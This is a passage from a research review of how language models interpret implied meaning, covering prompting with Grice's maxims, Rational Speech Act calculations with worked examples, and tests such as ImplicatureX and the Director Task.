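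Chain-of-thought prompting hardly changed the number of literal errors in the English stories, but their share of all errors rose because the prompting removed some of the others. In the English sitcom dialogues, literal errors increased from about 26 to 28 in every 100 answers.

Longer reasoning may encourage models to check what the words strictly entail. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only how long models thought before answering. In 30 of 40 open reasoning models, more thinking produced more literal readings of "some", "or" or both. Qwen3-8B was more likely to take "some" to mean "not all" when they stopped it early in its thinking than when it hadn't thought at all, but less likely to after its full reasoning. But more thinking improved the same model's grasp of figurative language and indirect answers, which are closer to what Cao and colleagues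 tested, so a habit of checking entailments only partly explains their result.

Literal errors make up a smaller share of people's errors than of models' errors. In the Chinese irony dialogues, 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's. People made only about 20 errors on that task, so their figure is imprecise, but the share was higher for models in all six comparisons across the two languages.

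### Why strong models gain little

Guidance helps only if a model can follow it and still makes mistakes that the guidance can correct, so the weakest models do not benefit most. The smallest models gained least from the summary of Grice's theory, and the two smallest that Cao and colleagues tested had mixed results. *PRiME* (2025), a test of implied meaning in mental health contexts, found larger gains from reasoning and background knowledge in small models such as Gemma2-2B, but Llama-3.2-1B still scored close to zero in some categories.

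Some strong models have little room to improve. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 chose the right meaning in 94% of 200 dialogues from *My Own Swordsman* without being shown any solved examples. Native speakers averaged 93.1% on a sample of the same questions. Gemini-3.5-Flash also has little room to improve on the constructed stories. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4o, at 82%, hardly benefited from the prompts that Arai and Ren tested, or why Gemini's scores fell. The two-step procedure might explain the fall, because mistakes in the written reasoning could turn correct answers into wrong ones, and a model that is already right 93% of the time has few errors to fix in return.

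Another possibility is that training has already taught strong models to consider the context and the speaker's intent, so an instruction to do so adds nothing, even when their scores leave room for improvement. This fits the results from DRInQ, but it fits GPT-4o's results on PragMega less well, because the summary of Grice's theory did help it there. GPT-4o either hadn't learned that way of reasoning or didn't use it without being prompted.

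Some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about the answer key. Sato and colleagues suspect that some items GPT-4o still got wrong have no "definitive correct answer", in which case its performance may already have been as high as their test could measure. Native speakers scored only 66% on English humour in the sitcom dialogues, where the right answer is whatever punchline the scriptwriters used. In one dialogue, a man who has just broken up with his girlfriend asks what the bright side is, and the correct reply is "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." A model can't work out which of several passable jokes the writers preferred by reasoning about the speaker's mind. In one *VakyArth* task, all four models failed the same 24.7% of items, which could mean that those items are very hard or that the answer key is doubtful for some of them.

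The best explanation for Gemini's failure to gain on the short stories is that it had little room to improve. Disputed answers probably matter most for humour and the hard subset of DRInQ. Strong models may plausibly have already learned the guidance, but these experiments don't test this separately from the other explanations. A better test would use only items that people answer unanimously and strong models still get wrong. If guidance failed there too, neither lack of room to improve nor disputed answers could be the reason.

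### Whether users prefer the replies

Chatbots have to reply to people, and a model that is good at choosing an implied meaning from a list may not be as good at explaining it. In the study by Yue and colleagues, CausalLM-14B chose the right meaning 78.5% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But when both had to explain the implied meaning in their own words, raters found CausalLM-14B's explanations less reasonable than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

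Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested whether users like replies better when the model takes into account what they imply. They wrote 30 messages, each from a user who mainly wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling. Five models answered each message with and without an extra instruction that named the user's purpose and described a suitable reply. For example, one instruction said that the user was expressing emotions and that the model should acknowledge them.

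In the main experiment, 84 people rated the replies on five-point scales without seeing the two versions side by side. They gave higher ratings to replies written with the instruction. The gain in relevance ranged from 0.21 points for requests for information to 0.36 for expressions of feeling. Quality improved by 0.33 points for feelings and 0.40 for guidance, but by only 0.07 for information, which could easily be due to chance. Weaker models did not benefit significantly more than stronger ones.

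In a follow-up, 29 people compared the replies directly and preferred the version with the instruction in 196 of 290 choices, or 67.6%. That figure overstates how often users in general would prefer it, because Hota and Jokinen used only ten pairs of replies, drawn from those where individual ratings in the main experiment had differed by more than two points.

In both experiments, the instruction stated what the user wanted, so the models did not have to infer it. When the models had to sort the 30 messages into the three kinds themselves, GPT-4o agreed with the most common human answer on 26, Llama 2 on 15, and GPT-3.5 on only 10, no better than guessing. A system that used a weaker model to choose the instruction would often choose the wrong one. People sometimes disagreed too, and on one message the most common answer got only 43% of the votes.

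Some of the messages also left little to infer. One user describes trouble with deadlines and then asks, "Can you recommend any effective strategies or tools". An instruction to provide practical steps may improve the reply to such a message because it specifies a useful format. Hota and Jokinen would have needed a third version, with equally specific advice about format but no mention of the user's purpose, to separate this effect from the effect of stating the purpose.

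One of the pairs in the follow-up shows that a model can understand a user and still reply badly. The user writes that seeing the community support a local cause has restored their faith in humanity. The reply written with the instruction shares the user's enthusiasm, while the one written without it accurately describes the user's feelings in the third person but never responds to them.

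## Prompts built on a probabilistic model of speaker and listener

Grice's account explains how a listener can get from "some students passed" to "not all of them did", but it doesn't quantify how confident she should be. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses this kind of reasoning as a probability calculation. Some researchers describe the reasoning in a prompt and ask a language model to imitate it. Others write a program that performs the calculation and uses the language model only to supply the probabilities.

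### The calculation for "some" and "all"

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out the basic version in three steps. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who knows only what words mean. When she hears an utterance *u*, she rules out every state of the world *s* in which *u* is false:

L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)

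P(*s*) is how probable she thought the state was beforehand, and ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

The speaker, S₁, knows the true state and favours utterances that would lead the literal listener to it:

S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)])

C(*u*) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of saying something long. The number α, called the speaker's rationality, sets how strongly the speaker prefers the best utterance. If α is 1 and every utterance has the same cost, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to L₀(*s* | *u*).

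Finally, the pragmatic listener, L₁, reasons back from the utterance to the state by Bayes' rule. She weighs how probable each state was beforehand against how likely the speaker would have been to say *u* in it:

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S₁(*u* | *s*)

Suppose either only some of the students passed or all of them did, and the two states are equally likely. The speaker can say "some" or "all" with equal effort, and α is 1.

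| Step | Some but not all passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener hears "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Speaker says "all" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

*The first, second and last rows give the probability of each state. The other two give the probability of each utterance in that state.*

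"Some" is true whether only some or all of the students passed, so the literal listener gives each state probability 1/2. If only some passed, "all" is false and the speaker has to say "some". If all of them passed, "all" leads the literal listener to the right state with probability 1 and "some" does so with probability 1/2. The speaker therefore prefers "all" by two to one and says "some" with probability 1/3. When the pragmatic listener hears "some", she compares the speaker's probabilities of saying it in the two states, 1 and 1/3, and concludes with probability 3/4 that not all the students passed.

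A more rational speaker makes the inference stronger. With α at 2, the probability rises to 5/6. Prior beliefs can outweigh the inference. If the pragmatic listener had thought it three times as likely that everyone passed, she would be undecided. The calculation also assumes that the speaker knows how many students passed.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula rewards truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

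### Why the alternatives matter

The listener gave "not all" a probability of 3/4 because "all" was the only other thing the speaker could have said. If the speaker could also have said "some but not all" with no penalty for its length, he would say plain "some" with probability 1/3 in both states, and the implicature would disappear. Penalizing the longer phrase restores part of the implicature. If the penalty cuts that phrase's weight in the speaker's choice to a quarter, the listener gives "not all" a probability of 2/3.

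The result therefore depends on which alternatives the researcher includes and how heavily the model penalizes each one. Scontras and colleagues call the choice of alternatives an open issue for pragmatic theories in general, and say that modellers have not settled on best practices.

Omar's answer is even harder to interpret. If Lena considers only "yes" and "no" as alternatives, both would have been clearer than a remark about an exam, so she cannot tell from the comparison which one he meant. She also needs to know that people with early exams tend to stay in. A program for open-ended conversation would need a source for both the alternatives and this kind of knowledge, and a language model is an obvious candidate.

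### Exaggerated and rounded prices

The basic calculation can't handle exaggeration or irony. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²* that the pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any state in which the utterance is literally false. A listener like this who hears "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard has to conclude that the speaker likes blizzards.

In 2014, Justine Kao and colleagues solved this for prices by adding the speaker's feelings and goals to the calculation. Suppose Bob says that his kettle cost $10,000. A literal listener would get the price wrong but correctly believe that Bob found the kettle expensive. If that feeling is all Bob wants to convey, the remark serves his purpose. The pragmatic listener considers each goal Bob might have and how rarely kettles cost $10,000, and concludes that he is exaggerating. The same model explains why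 people take "$50" to mean about $50 but "$48" to mean exactly $48.

In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of task to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone says what a kettle, watch or laptop cost, and the model estimates how likely various true prices are. With a direct prompt, the models were too literal. Only Claude consistently became more likely to infer exaggeration as the stated price rose. People slightly preferred the exact reading of precise numbers, while the models strongly preferred the exact reading of round ones.

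Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested the models' background knowledge separately by asking how likely each price was and how likely a buyer would be to find it expensive. The models' estimates of prices correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, and their estimates of buyers' feelings at 0.78 to 0.97. When a program ran Kao's calculation with these estimates, its interpretations correlated with people's at more than 0.9. The models' direct answers correlated with the program's at only 0.635 at best. Tsvilodub and colleagues concluded that the models had the necessary knowledge but failed to reason with it.

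A prompt containing one solved example was meant to repair the reasoning. In the example, Anne says that her toaster cost $1,000. The solution is that she may want to convey the price, her attitude or both, but toasters rarely cost that much, so she is probably exaggerating because she is upset. Of two shorter versions, one kept only the reasoning about Anne's goals and the other kept only the reasoning about normal prices.

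| Model | Direct prompt | Full reasoning | Goals only | Normal prices only | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

*Correlation with people's interpretations, from Tsvilodub and colleagues. The program in the last column takes both background knowledge and the speaker's likely utterances from the language model.*

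The full reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini considerably and Claude only slightly. But a reminder about normal prices worked better in all three, so the whole theory wasn't necessary. This fits the diagnosis that the models have learned what a kettle costs but fail to use that information. The shorter example, about prices, may also have been easier to copy. Its question is how likely it is that the toaster really cost $50, which is like the test questions, and $50 is one of the test prices. The question in the full example is whether Anne thinks the toaster is expensive. The matching question can't fully explain the result, though, because the goals-only example also has a question about $50 and did worse than the full reasoning.

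The solved example in the prompt goes through considerations from the theory and then states an answer of 0.9 without any arithmetic, so a model that follows it may produce a sensible argument and still choose a number that the calculation would not give. The program always combines the probabilities correctly, but the accuracy of its answer depends on the probabilities it receives. Its agreement with people fell from above 0.9 to between 0.76 and 0.80 when it also relied on the models to judge what a speaker would say. Some of the models' difficulty may therefore be in predicting speakers, not only in drawing conclusions from what they know.

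Tsvilodub and colleagues also fitted two of the program's settings, including one that evens out extreme probabilities, to people's answers. This gave the program an advantage that makes its scores hard to compare with the prompts'.

### Prompting for one part of the theory

In *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, Mühlenbernd (2026) tested prompts based on two parts of the theory: what else the speaker could have said, and the speaker's state of mind. In one scenario, Jamie tells either an insurance agent or a friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". In an earlier experiment, 371 people rated speakers like Jamie on qualities such as competence and helpfulness. They judged precise speakers more favorably on most of these qualities, especially when the situation called for precision.

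The three models Mühlenbernd tested reproduced the direction of all ten effects found in people, whatever the prompt, but often exaggerated their size. Claude Sonnet 4's effects differed from people's by 54% on average with a basic prompt. A prompt meant to draw attention to alternative wordings raised this to 72%, and a prompt about what the speaker might know and want lowered it to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's effects differed by 148% with the basic prompt, 209% with the prompt about wordings and 85% with the prompt about the speaker. GPT-4o-mini, which was closest to people with the basic prompt, changed little. Combining the two added prompts reduced the error in all three models, but for Gemini it helped much less than the prompt about the speaker alone.

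Mühlenbernd suggests that a model exaggerates contrasts when it thinks about alternatives without also considering why the speaker chose those words. The wording of the prompts offers a simpler explanation. The prompt about the speaker includes instructions to make a "balanced social evaluation" and not to assume a single motive, which could make any model's ratings more moderate. More moderate ratings would help the two models that exaggerated but do little for the one that mostly did not. The prompt about alternatives contains hardly any comparison of them, and its solved example is just a statement that an approximate time can be a polite answer. Both prompts instruct the model to reply with only a number, so it cannot write out the reasoning they describe.

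Comparing alternatives did seem to help when Park and colleagues trained Qwen3 to do it, using practice problems that the model itself had written and checked.

### Understanding clues and giving them

In the party game Wavelength, one player sees a target on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and the other guesses its position. On a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person gave the clue "early winter" for a target of 70, and people guessed 76 on average. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, made 100 such problems and tested 13 language models as guessers and as clue-givers. They compared direct prompts, chain-of-thought prompts and a program that applied the Rational Speech Act calculation to each model's probabilities.

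The largest models guessed almost as accurately as people, even with a direct prompt. Chain-of-thought improved guesses, but the program added no significant further gain. Poor alternatives were probably not the reason, because Qwen3-32B's guesses with the program were off by 11.0 points on average when it generated the alternative clues itself and by only 11.3 when the much weaker Qwen3-4B generated them. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models were too confident in their first guesses for the calculation to change much.

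They also point out that the models may already be reasoning pragmatically. The program treats a model's first guess as a literal listener's, but a model trained on human conversation is not a literal listener. In the example with "some", if the supposedly literal listener already gives "not all" a probability of 3/4, the calculation raises it to 5/6, effectively counting the same evidence twice.

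The program was much more useful for giving clues. It had the model generate 32 candidates, then weighted each one by how likely the model was to produce it and how likely a listener was to recover the target from it:

S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ S₀(*u* | *s*) × L₀(*s* | *u*)

S₀ is the model as an ordinary clue-giver, and L₀ is the model as a guesser with a direct prompt.

| Who guessed | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Direct + program | Chain-of-thought + program | Human clues |
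|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 14.4 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama3-70B | 15.2 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

*Average distance between guess and target for clues from Qwen3-32B and from people, from Qiu and colleagues. Lower is better.*

When Qwen3-32B was prompted directly for a clue to a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, it gave "jeans", and people guessed 84. With the program, it chose "novella", and people guessed 49, which was closer. The program checks how a listener will take a clue, which a direct prompt does not require. Using 32 candidates also worked better than using 10.

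But the program picks clues that work for a model, and these don't always work for people. Qwen3-32B guessed better from its own selected clues than from the human ones, whereas people guessed best from the human clues. This comparison slightly disadvantages the model, because Qiu and colleagues kept only the best of about six human clues for each problem, judged by how well other people guessed from them.

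### Adding irony to the calculation

To let the calculation reach non-literal meanings, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues add a rhetorical strategy, such as speaking literally or ironically. The listener works out what the utterance would mean under each strategy *r*, then averages the results according to how likely each strategy is in the context *c*:

L₁(*m* | *c*, *u*) = Σᵣ L₁(*m* | *c*, *u*, *r*) × P(*r* | *c*, *u*)

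Here *m* is the intended meaning. If "The weather is amazing" is probably ironic, most of the probability goes to the meaning that the weather is terrible. Unlike Kao's version, this one doesn't need to specify why the speaker chose irony.

The method was tested with Mistral-7B on 25 ironic scenarios in the style of PragMega and 25 sincere ones. Without the method, Mistral gave the right meaning an average probability of 0.48 in the ironic scenarios and 0.95 in the sincere ones. The best version of the method raised the ironic average above 0.8 but lowered the sincere average to 0.77. When asked to recognise irony, Mistral gave it a probability of 0.88 when it was present, but also 0.45 when the speaker was sincere. The method therefore made Mistral less likely to take irony literally but more likely to read irony into sincere remarks.

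That best version classified the remark as ironic or not and interpreted it accordingly, without reasoning about what else the speaker could have said. It gave the right meaning an average probability of 0.85 across all 50 scenarios. Adding the rest of the calculation gave 0.84. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also removed the model's expectations about which meanings were likely in context, the average fell to 0.51. So the success came from background knowledge and the question about irony, not from the reasoning between speaker and listener.

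They attribute the problem to the alternative remarks used in the calculation. In one scenario, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." When asked what else the teacher might have said, a language model suggested remarks like "Her scores were well below average." Most suggestions were literal ways of expressing what the teacher meant. Each such alternative lowers the calculated probability that a speaker with that meaning would choose the ironic remark, and so lowers the probability of the correct interpretation. The same thing happens in the "some" example. When "some but not all" was an alternative that took equal effort to say, the probability of "not all" was 1/2. Adding "only some", which means the same thing, lowers it to 3/8.

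### Programs that generate their own alternatives

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, July 2026) divides the work into separate modules. A language model generates alternative utterances or meanings, further model calls evaluate them, and fixed rules select among them. The paper's three programs don't use the Rational Speech Act calculation, but they depend on alternatives in the same way.

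One program interprets unusual wording, such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die." This wording suggests an unusual death, because a speaker would normally say "killed" for an ordinary killing. For each possible event, a language model proposes what a speaker would normally say, and the program rules out the event if that wording is simpler than the actual utterance. With GPT-3.5, the program found the unusual meaning about 80% of the time, while the same model with a direct prompt almost always chose the ordinary one. For plain wording like "killed", the program was also right only about 80% of the time, while the direct prompt was almost always right. The test had just 15 scenarios, and the researchers had adjusted the prompt for judging simplicity during development.

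Another program handles a wider range of implicatures. It checks a remark against Grice's maxims, picks the most plausible violation, proposes four interpretations and chooses the answer option that fits most of them. It improved accuracy for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B but not for GPT-4o. On average across the three models, it was more accurate than a direct prompt even when the maxims were left out or replaced by irrelevant statements, such as that the answer "provides evidence that Paris is in France". Accuracy was highest with Grice's maxims, but much of the benefit apparently came from proposing interpretations before considering the options.

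The models were better at proposing alternatives than at evaluating them. People rated the proposed interpretations about as natural as pragmatic interpretations written by the researchers. But the module that checked which maxims were violated flagged almost every one, far more than people did. In the remaining program, which describes one object so that a listener can tell it from others, the evaluator sometimes did not detect that a description already identified the right object. Evaluation may improve with stronger models, since most of these checks used GPT-3.5.

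The Rational Speech Act calculation needs alternatives that differ in meaning, which natural-sounding ones don't always do. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest generating alternatives separately for each possible meaning, so that they don't all express the same one. For "some", this could still produce both "all" and "some but not all", so the program would also need a good estimate of how much effort each phrase takes the speaker.

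## Implied meaning that depends on what the speaker knows

When a teacher who has marked every exam paper says that some of the students passed, her listener can conclude that not all of them did. If she has marked only half the papers, the listener cannot conclude this, because the teacher could not have said "all" without guessing. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) therefore counts the speaker's full knowledge among the assumptions behind the inference from "some" to "not all".

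Many tests of implied meaning never challenge this assumption. Omar knows whether he is going to Lena's party, and most people who give indirect answers in tests like LUDWIG also know the answer to the question they are asked. A model can do well on such items without considering what the speaker knows.

### Adding the speaker's knowledge to the calculation

In the Rational Speech Act example, the listener gave "not all" a probability of 3/4 because she assumed the speaker knew the results. Suppose instead that the speaker knows them with probability *k*, whatever the results are. An uninformed speaker knows only that at least some students passed and so has to say "some".

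If not all the students passed, the speaker says "some" whether she is informed or not. If all of them passed, an informed speaker says "some" with probability 1/3, as before, and an uninformed one says it with probability 1. Together that makes

*k* × 1/3 + (1 − *k*) × 1 = 1 − 2*k*/3

The two states are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

P(not all | "some") = 1 / (1 + 1 − 2*k*/3) = 1 / (2 − 2*k*/3)

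When the speaker is fully informed, *k* is 1 and the probability of "not all" is 0.75. It falls to 0.6 when *k* is 0.5, and to 0.5, the listener's starting probability, when *k* is 0. The implicature weakens gradually as the listener becomes less sure that the speaker knows.

The listener also learns something about what the speaker knows. Scontras and colleagues point out that a strong word like "all" is evidence that the speaker is well informed. If *k* is 0.5 in this example, the probability that she is informed rises to 1 when the listener hears "all", because an uninformed speaker can't say it, and falls to 0.4 when the listener hears "some".

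### What people do with a partly informed speaker

In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) tested whether people make this adjustment. Participants read that letters to Laura's company almost always contain checks and that three arrived today. Laura then says on the phone how many she has looked at and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks, from zero to three, to show how confident they were in each. Because checks are so common, a low bet on three would have to come from Laura's choice of words.

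When Laura had looked at all three letters, people bet much less on three than on two, so they had drawn the implicature. When she had looked at only one or two letters, they did not bet significantly less on three than on two. That alone is weak evidence that they had not drawn the implicature, but in both of these conditions they also bet significantly more on three than when she had looked at all three letters.

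These results exclude many participants who did not accept that Laura was uninformed. Even when told that she had looked at two of the three letters, people bet $35 on average that she knew exactly how many had checks, perhaps because they thought she had found out some other way. In the simple calculation above, a *k* of 0.35 still gives "not all" a probability of 0.57, so such a listener could reasonably draw a weak implicature. Goodman and Stuhlmüller first analysed only the responses that matched the intended level of knowledge, which left 29 of 50 in this condition. When they then included everyone and used each person's own bets about Laura's knowledge, their model's predictions still correlated with people's answers at 0.95.

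A second experiment replaced "some" with numbers. If Laura has looked at two of the three letters and says that one has a check, the letter she hasn't opened could have one too, so the total could be one or two but not three. People's bets followed this pattern. They bet significantly more on one than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two.

Goodman and Stuhlmüller use this result to argue against the view that grammar or a fixed rule produces scalar implicatures. Such a rule could include an exception for ignorant speakers, but it would have to be extended further to explain why partial knowledge removes only part of an implicature. The result is good evidence that listeners consider what the speaker has seen, but weaker evidence that they simulate her mind, since they could treat her remark as a report on two letters and then allow for the third.

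The experiment also made Laura's knowledge hard to overlook. Immediately before the crucial sentence, she said how many letters she had opened, and every participant saw all three levels of access. In the card task that Katsos and Kissine describe, participants had to notice for themselves what the speaker could see, and even adults sometimes ignored it.

### Testing models on "some" and on requests

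Cameron Jones, Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen gave people and early language models a set of six theory-of-mind tasks called EPITOME (2024), which included a version of the Laura experiment. Another task concerned indirect requests. "It's cold in here" is a natural way to ask someone to turn on the heater, but not if the speaker knows that the heater is broken. The models matched people on several tasks, but made systematic errors on those that required working out an implied meaning from what someone knew. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

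More recent work on "some" shows that models can answer correctly without seeing the speaker's remark, a problem that would affect any such test. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduced ImplicatureX, a set of 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels it. The 46 scalar items come from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says that some places "nail them for tax", and the model has to judge whether it is true that not all places do. Gemma 3 27B got every scalar item right, as people did. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every one right when the researchers removed the speaker's remark and asked only whether the "not all" statement was true.

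These two models could answer "not all" without using the implicature. Few things are true of all places, so "not all places" is a safe guess about almost anything. A model that relies on this guess would pass an ordinary test of "some" but fail when the speaker had seen only part of the facts, because it would still answer "not all". A useful test therefore has to include uninformed speakers. It should probably also include other pairs of words, since *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that pairs differ in how strongly they suggest the implicature and that testing only "some" and "all" may overestimate a model's ability.

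### Recognising that an implicature no longer holds

ImplicatureX also tests whether models revise an inference when given new information. When Bo asks whether he can help with anything, Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This implies that Bo could buy them. If Aya then adds that Cai must have done it by now, Bo should become less confident that Cai needs him. A model passes an item if it first rates the implied statement as more likely true than false, then lowers that statement's probability after the second remark.

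| Kind of conversation | People recognise the implicature | Best model | People also recognise the cancellation | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed (144 items) | 91 | 81 | 90 | 76 |
| Recorded (50 items) | 78 | 60 | 72 | 40 |

*Share of items, in per cent, from Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues. The best model differs between columns.*

On the recorded conversations, every model shown except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance at recognising the implicature. People were scored slightly differently. They rated each statement from 1 to 7, and an implicature counted as recognised if its average rating was above the raters' own averages. Half the items they saw included a cancellation, which lowered those averages and made the threshold easier to pass. The gap between people and models may therefore be smaller than it looks.

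Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. On the recorded conversations, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 96% of items when the follow-up was irrelevant, but on only 32% when it strengthened the implicature and the same share when it cancelled it. The criterion for keeping a belief was less strict than the one for strengthening it, because the model only had to stay on the same side of 50% rather than raise its probability. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers, so if all ten were "true" before the follow-up, the estimate could not rise.

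The follow-ups in ImplicatureX cancel an implicature by adding information. None of them reveals that the speaker didn't know enough to imply it, as Laura does when she says she has opened only two letters. Doing well on ImplicatureX would show that a model can revise an interpretation, but not that it checks whether the speaker knew enough to support one.

### Wording that reveals ignorance

Some phrases imply that the speaker lacks exact information, which is called an ignorance implicature. If someone says that at least four students passed, a listener will usually suppose that the speaker doesn't know the exact number. The implicature explains why "A hexagon has at least five sides" sounds odd from anyone who knows what a hexagon is, even though it is true.

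*The influence of visual and linguistic cues on ignorance inference* (Cho and Maeng, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with pictures of eight boxes, four of which visibly contained apples or some other object. All eight boxes were open in one version, and two were closed in the other. The models judged whether it was appropriate to say that the boxes contained "four", "at least four" or "more than three" apples. In an earlier experiment with cards, people found "at least" most acceptable when some cards were face down, because the exact number was then unknown.

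Both models responded more to the wording than to the closed boxes. When two boxes were closed, GPT-4o became less likely to accept "at least four", the opposite of what people do, while Gemini became more likely to accept both "at least four" and "more than three". Cho and Maeng consider Gemini's result inconclusive because the closed boxes had no significant main effect. But in their analysis, the main effect covers only the plain "four", and the changes for the other two phrases differed significantly from the change for "four". Gemini therefore seems to have behaved more like people than Cho and Maeng conclude.

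Neither result reveals much about modelling other minds. The question mentioned no speaker, so the only ignorance involved was the model's own, because it could not see into two boxes. The models also had to answer "true" or "false", which may have encouraged them to judge literal truth, and "at least four" is literally true in both pictures.

### The Director Task

Differences in knowledge can affect what a request means even when nobody implies anything unusual. In the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and other psychologists developed, a participant and a director face each other across a set of shelves. Some compartments have opaque backs, so only the participant can see the objects in them. Suppose the director asks for the smallest star, and the smallest one is in one of these compartments. He can't mean that one, because he doesn't know it is there. The participant has to ignore it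 and choose the smallest star that both of them can see.

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, used computer-generated grids of sixteen compartments to run the task on four OpenAI models. They varied whether an object that the director couldn't see also fitted his description, and whether the participant had to reverse directions. The director's "leftmost" is the participant's rightmost, but "topmost" is the same for both.

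| Model | No hidden competitor | Hidden competitor | Top or bottom | Left or right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97 | 37 | 85 | 77 |
| o4-mini | 66 | 17 | 76 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 13 | 35 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 8 | 39 | 1 |

*Estimated accuracy, in per cent, when the director described positions from his own point of view, from Prunty and colleagues. The first two columns and the last two divide the same trials in different ways.*

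OpenAI's o3 handled reversed directions fairly well but usually failed when a hidden object competed with the right one. When Prunty and colleagues replaced the pictures with grids made of text characters, overall accuracy was higher but the pattern was similar, so difficulty interpreting the pictures can't fully explain the failures.

The prompt gave the models the information they needed to exclude the hidden objects. It explained that the user was standing on the opposite side, that dark backgrounds marked compartments the user couldn't see into, and that the user wanted an item "that they can see". The models could also write out their reasoning before answering. Even so, o3 chose correctly only 37% of the time.

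Another experiment suggests that using information about what someone else can see is harder than working it out. The models were shown a person in a room from above and had to say whether that person could see a number or letter on the floor. o4-mini was right between 81% and 99% of the time, depending on the angle, but it chose the right object only 17% of the time when the director could not see a competing object. The scenes are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap resembles the one in people who pass the Sally and Ann test and then overlook what a speaker can see.

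The study had no human group, and all four models have since been superseded. The results are therefore better evidence of what makes the task difficult than of how well current models would do.

### Worked examples for an agent

If a model has the relevant facts but doesn't use them, solved examples might show it how. Annese, Patania and colleagues tested this in *Who Sees What?* (August 2025), using a version of the Director Task in which the participant can act. One copy of o3-mini played the director and another played the matcher, who has to fetch an object. The matcher could move between locations, open containers or ask the director a question, and it wrote down its reasoning before each action.

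The examples came from a planning program that searched for the best sequence of actions. Annese and colleagues extracted three types of example from its search: complete routes to the goal, routes that led to new information, and single decisions compared with their alternatives. They had o3-mini write a justification for each step. The matcher received examples from six scenarios and was tested on a seventh, with five trials for each.

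| Scenario | What each can see | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Both see both objects, and the director names the target clearly | 100 | 100 |
| Perspective taking | The matcher sees both objects, the director only the target | 100 | 100 |
| Near | Both see both objects, and the target is closer to the matcher | 100 | 100 |
| Far | Both see both objects, and the wrong one is closer to the matcher | 20 | 0 |
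| Hidden | Only the director sees the target, and there is no other object | 100 | 100 |
| Distractor | The matcher sees only the wrong object, the director sees the target | 40 | 0–40 |
| Not That | The matcher sees only the wrong object, the director sees both | 0 | 0–20 |

*Share of trials in which the matcher's first choice was correct, in per cent, from Annese and colleagues. Ranges cover six sets of examples.*

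The examples did not improve accuracy in the simple scenarios, because the matcher already succeeded every time without them. In the harder scenarios, they did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy rose only in Not That, where one set of examples led to one success in five trials. Examples of single decisions slightly reduced unnecessary behaviour when they came from plans without questions, and the matcher asked 29 questions over the 35 trials instead of 32. The planning program would have needed 15.

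Even the perfect scores need some caution. In Near and Far, two objects fit the request and both participants can see both objects, so the matcher can only find out which one the director wants by asking. In Near, the matcher never asked, and it succeeded every time because the closer object was the right one. It almost always failed in Far, where the closer object was the wrong one. Annese and colleagues describe the matcher's strategy as taking the closest match and asking if unsure, which explains both results without assuming that the matcher considered the director's view. The perspective-taking scenario is better evidence that it did, since the matcher was close to both objects and chose the one the director could see.

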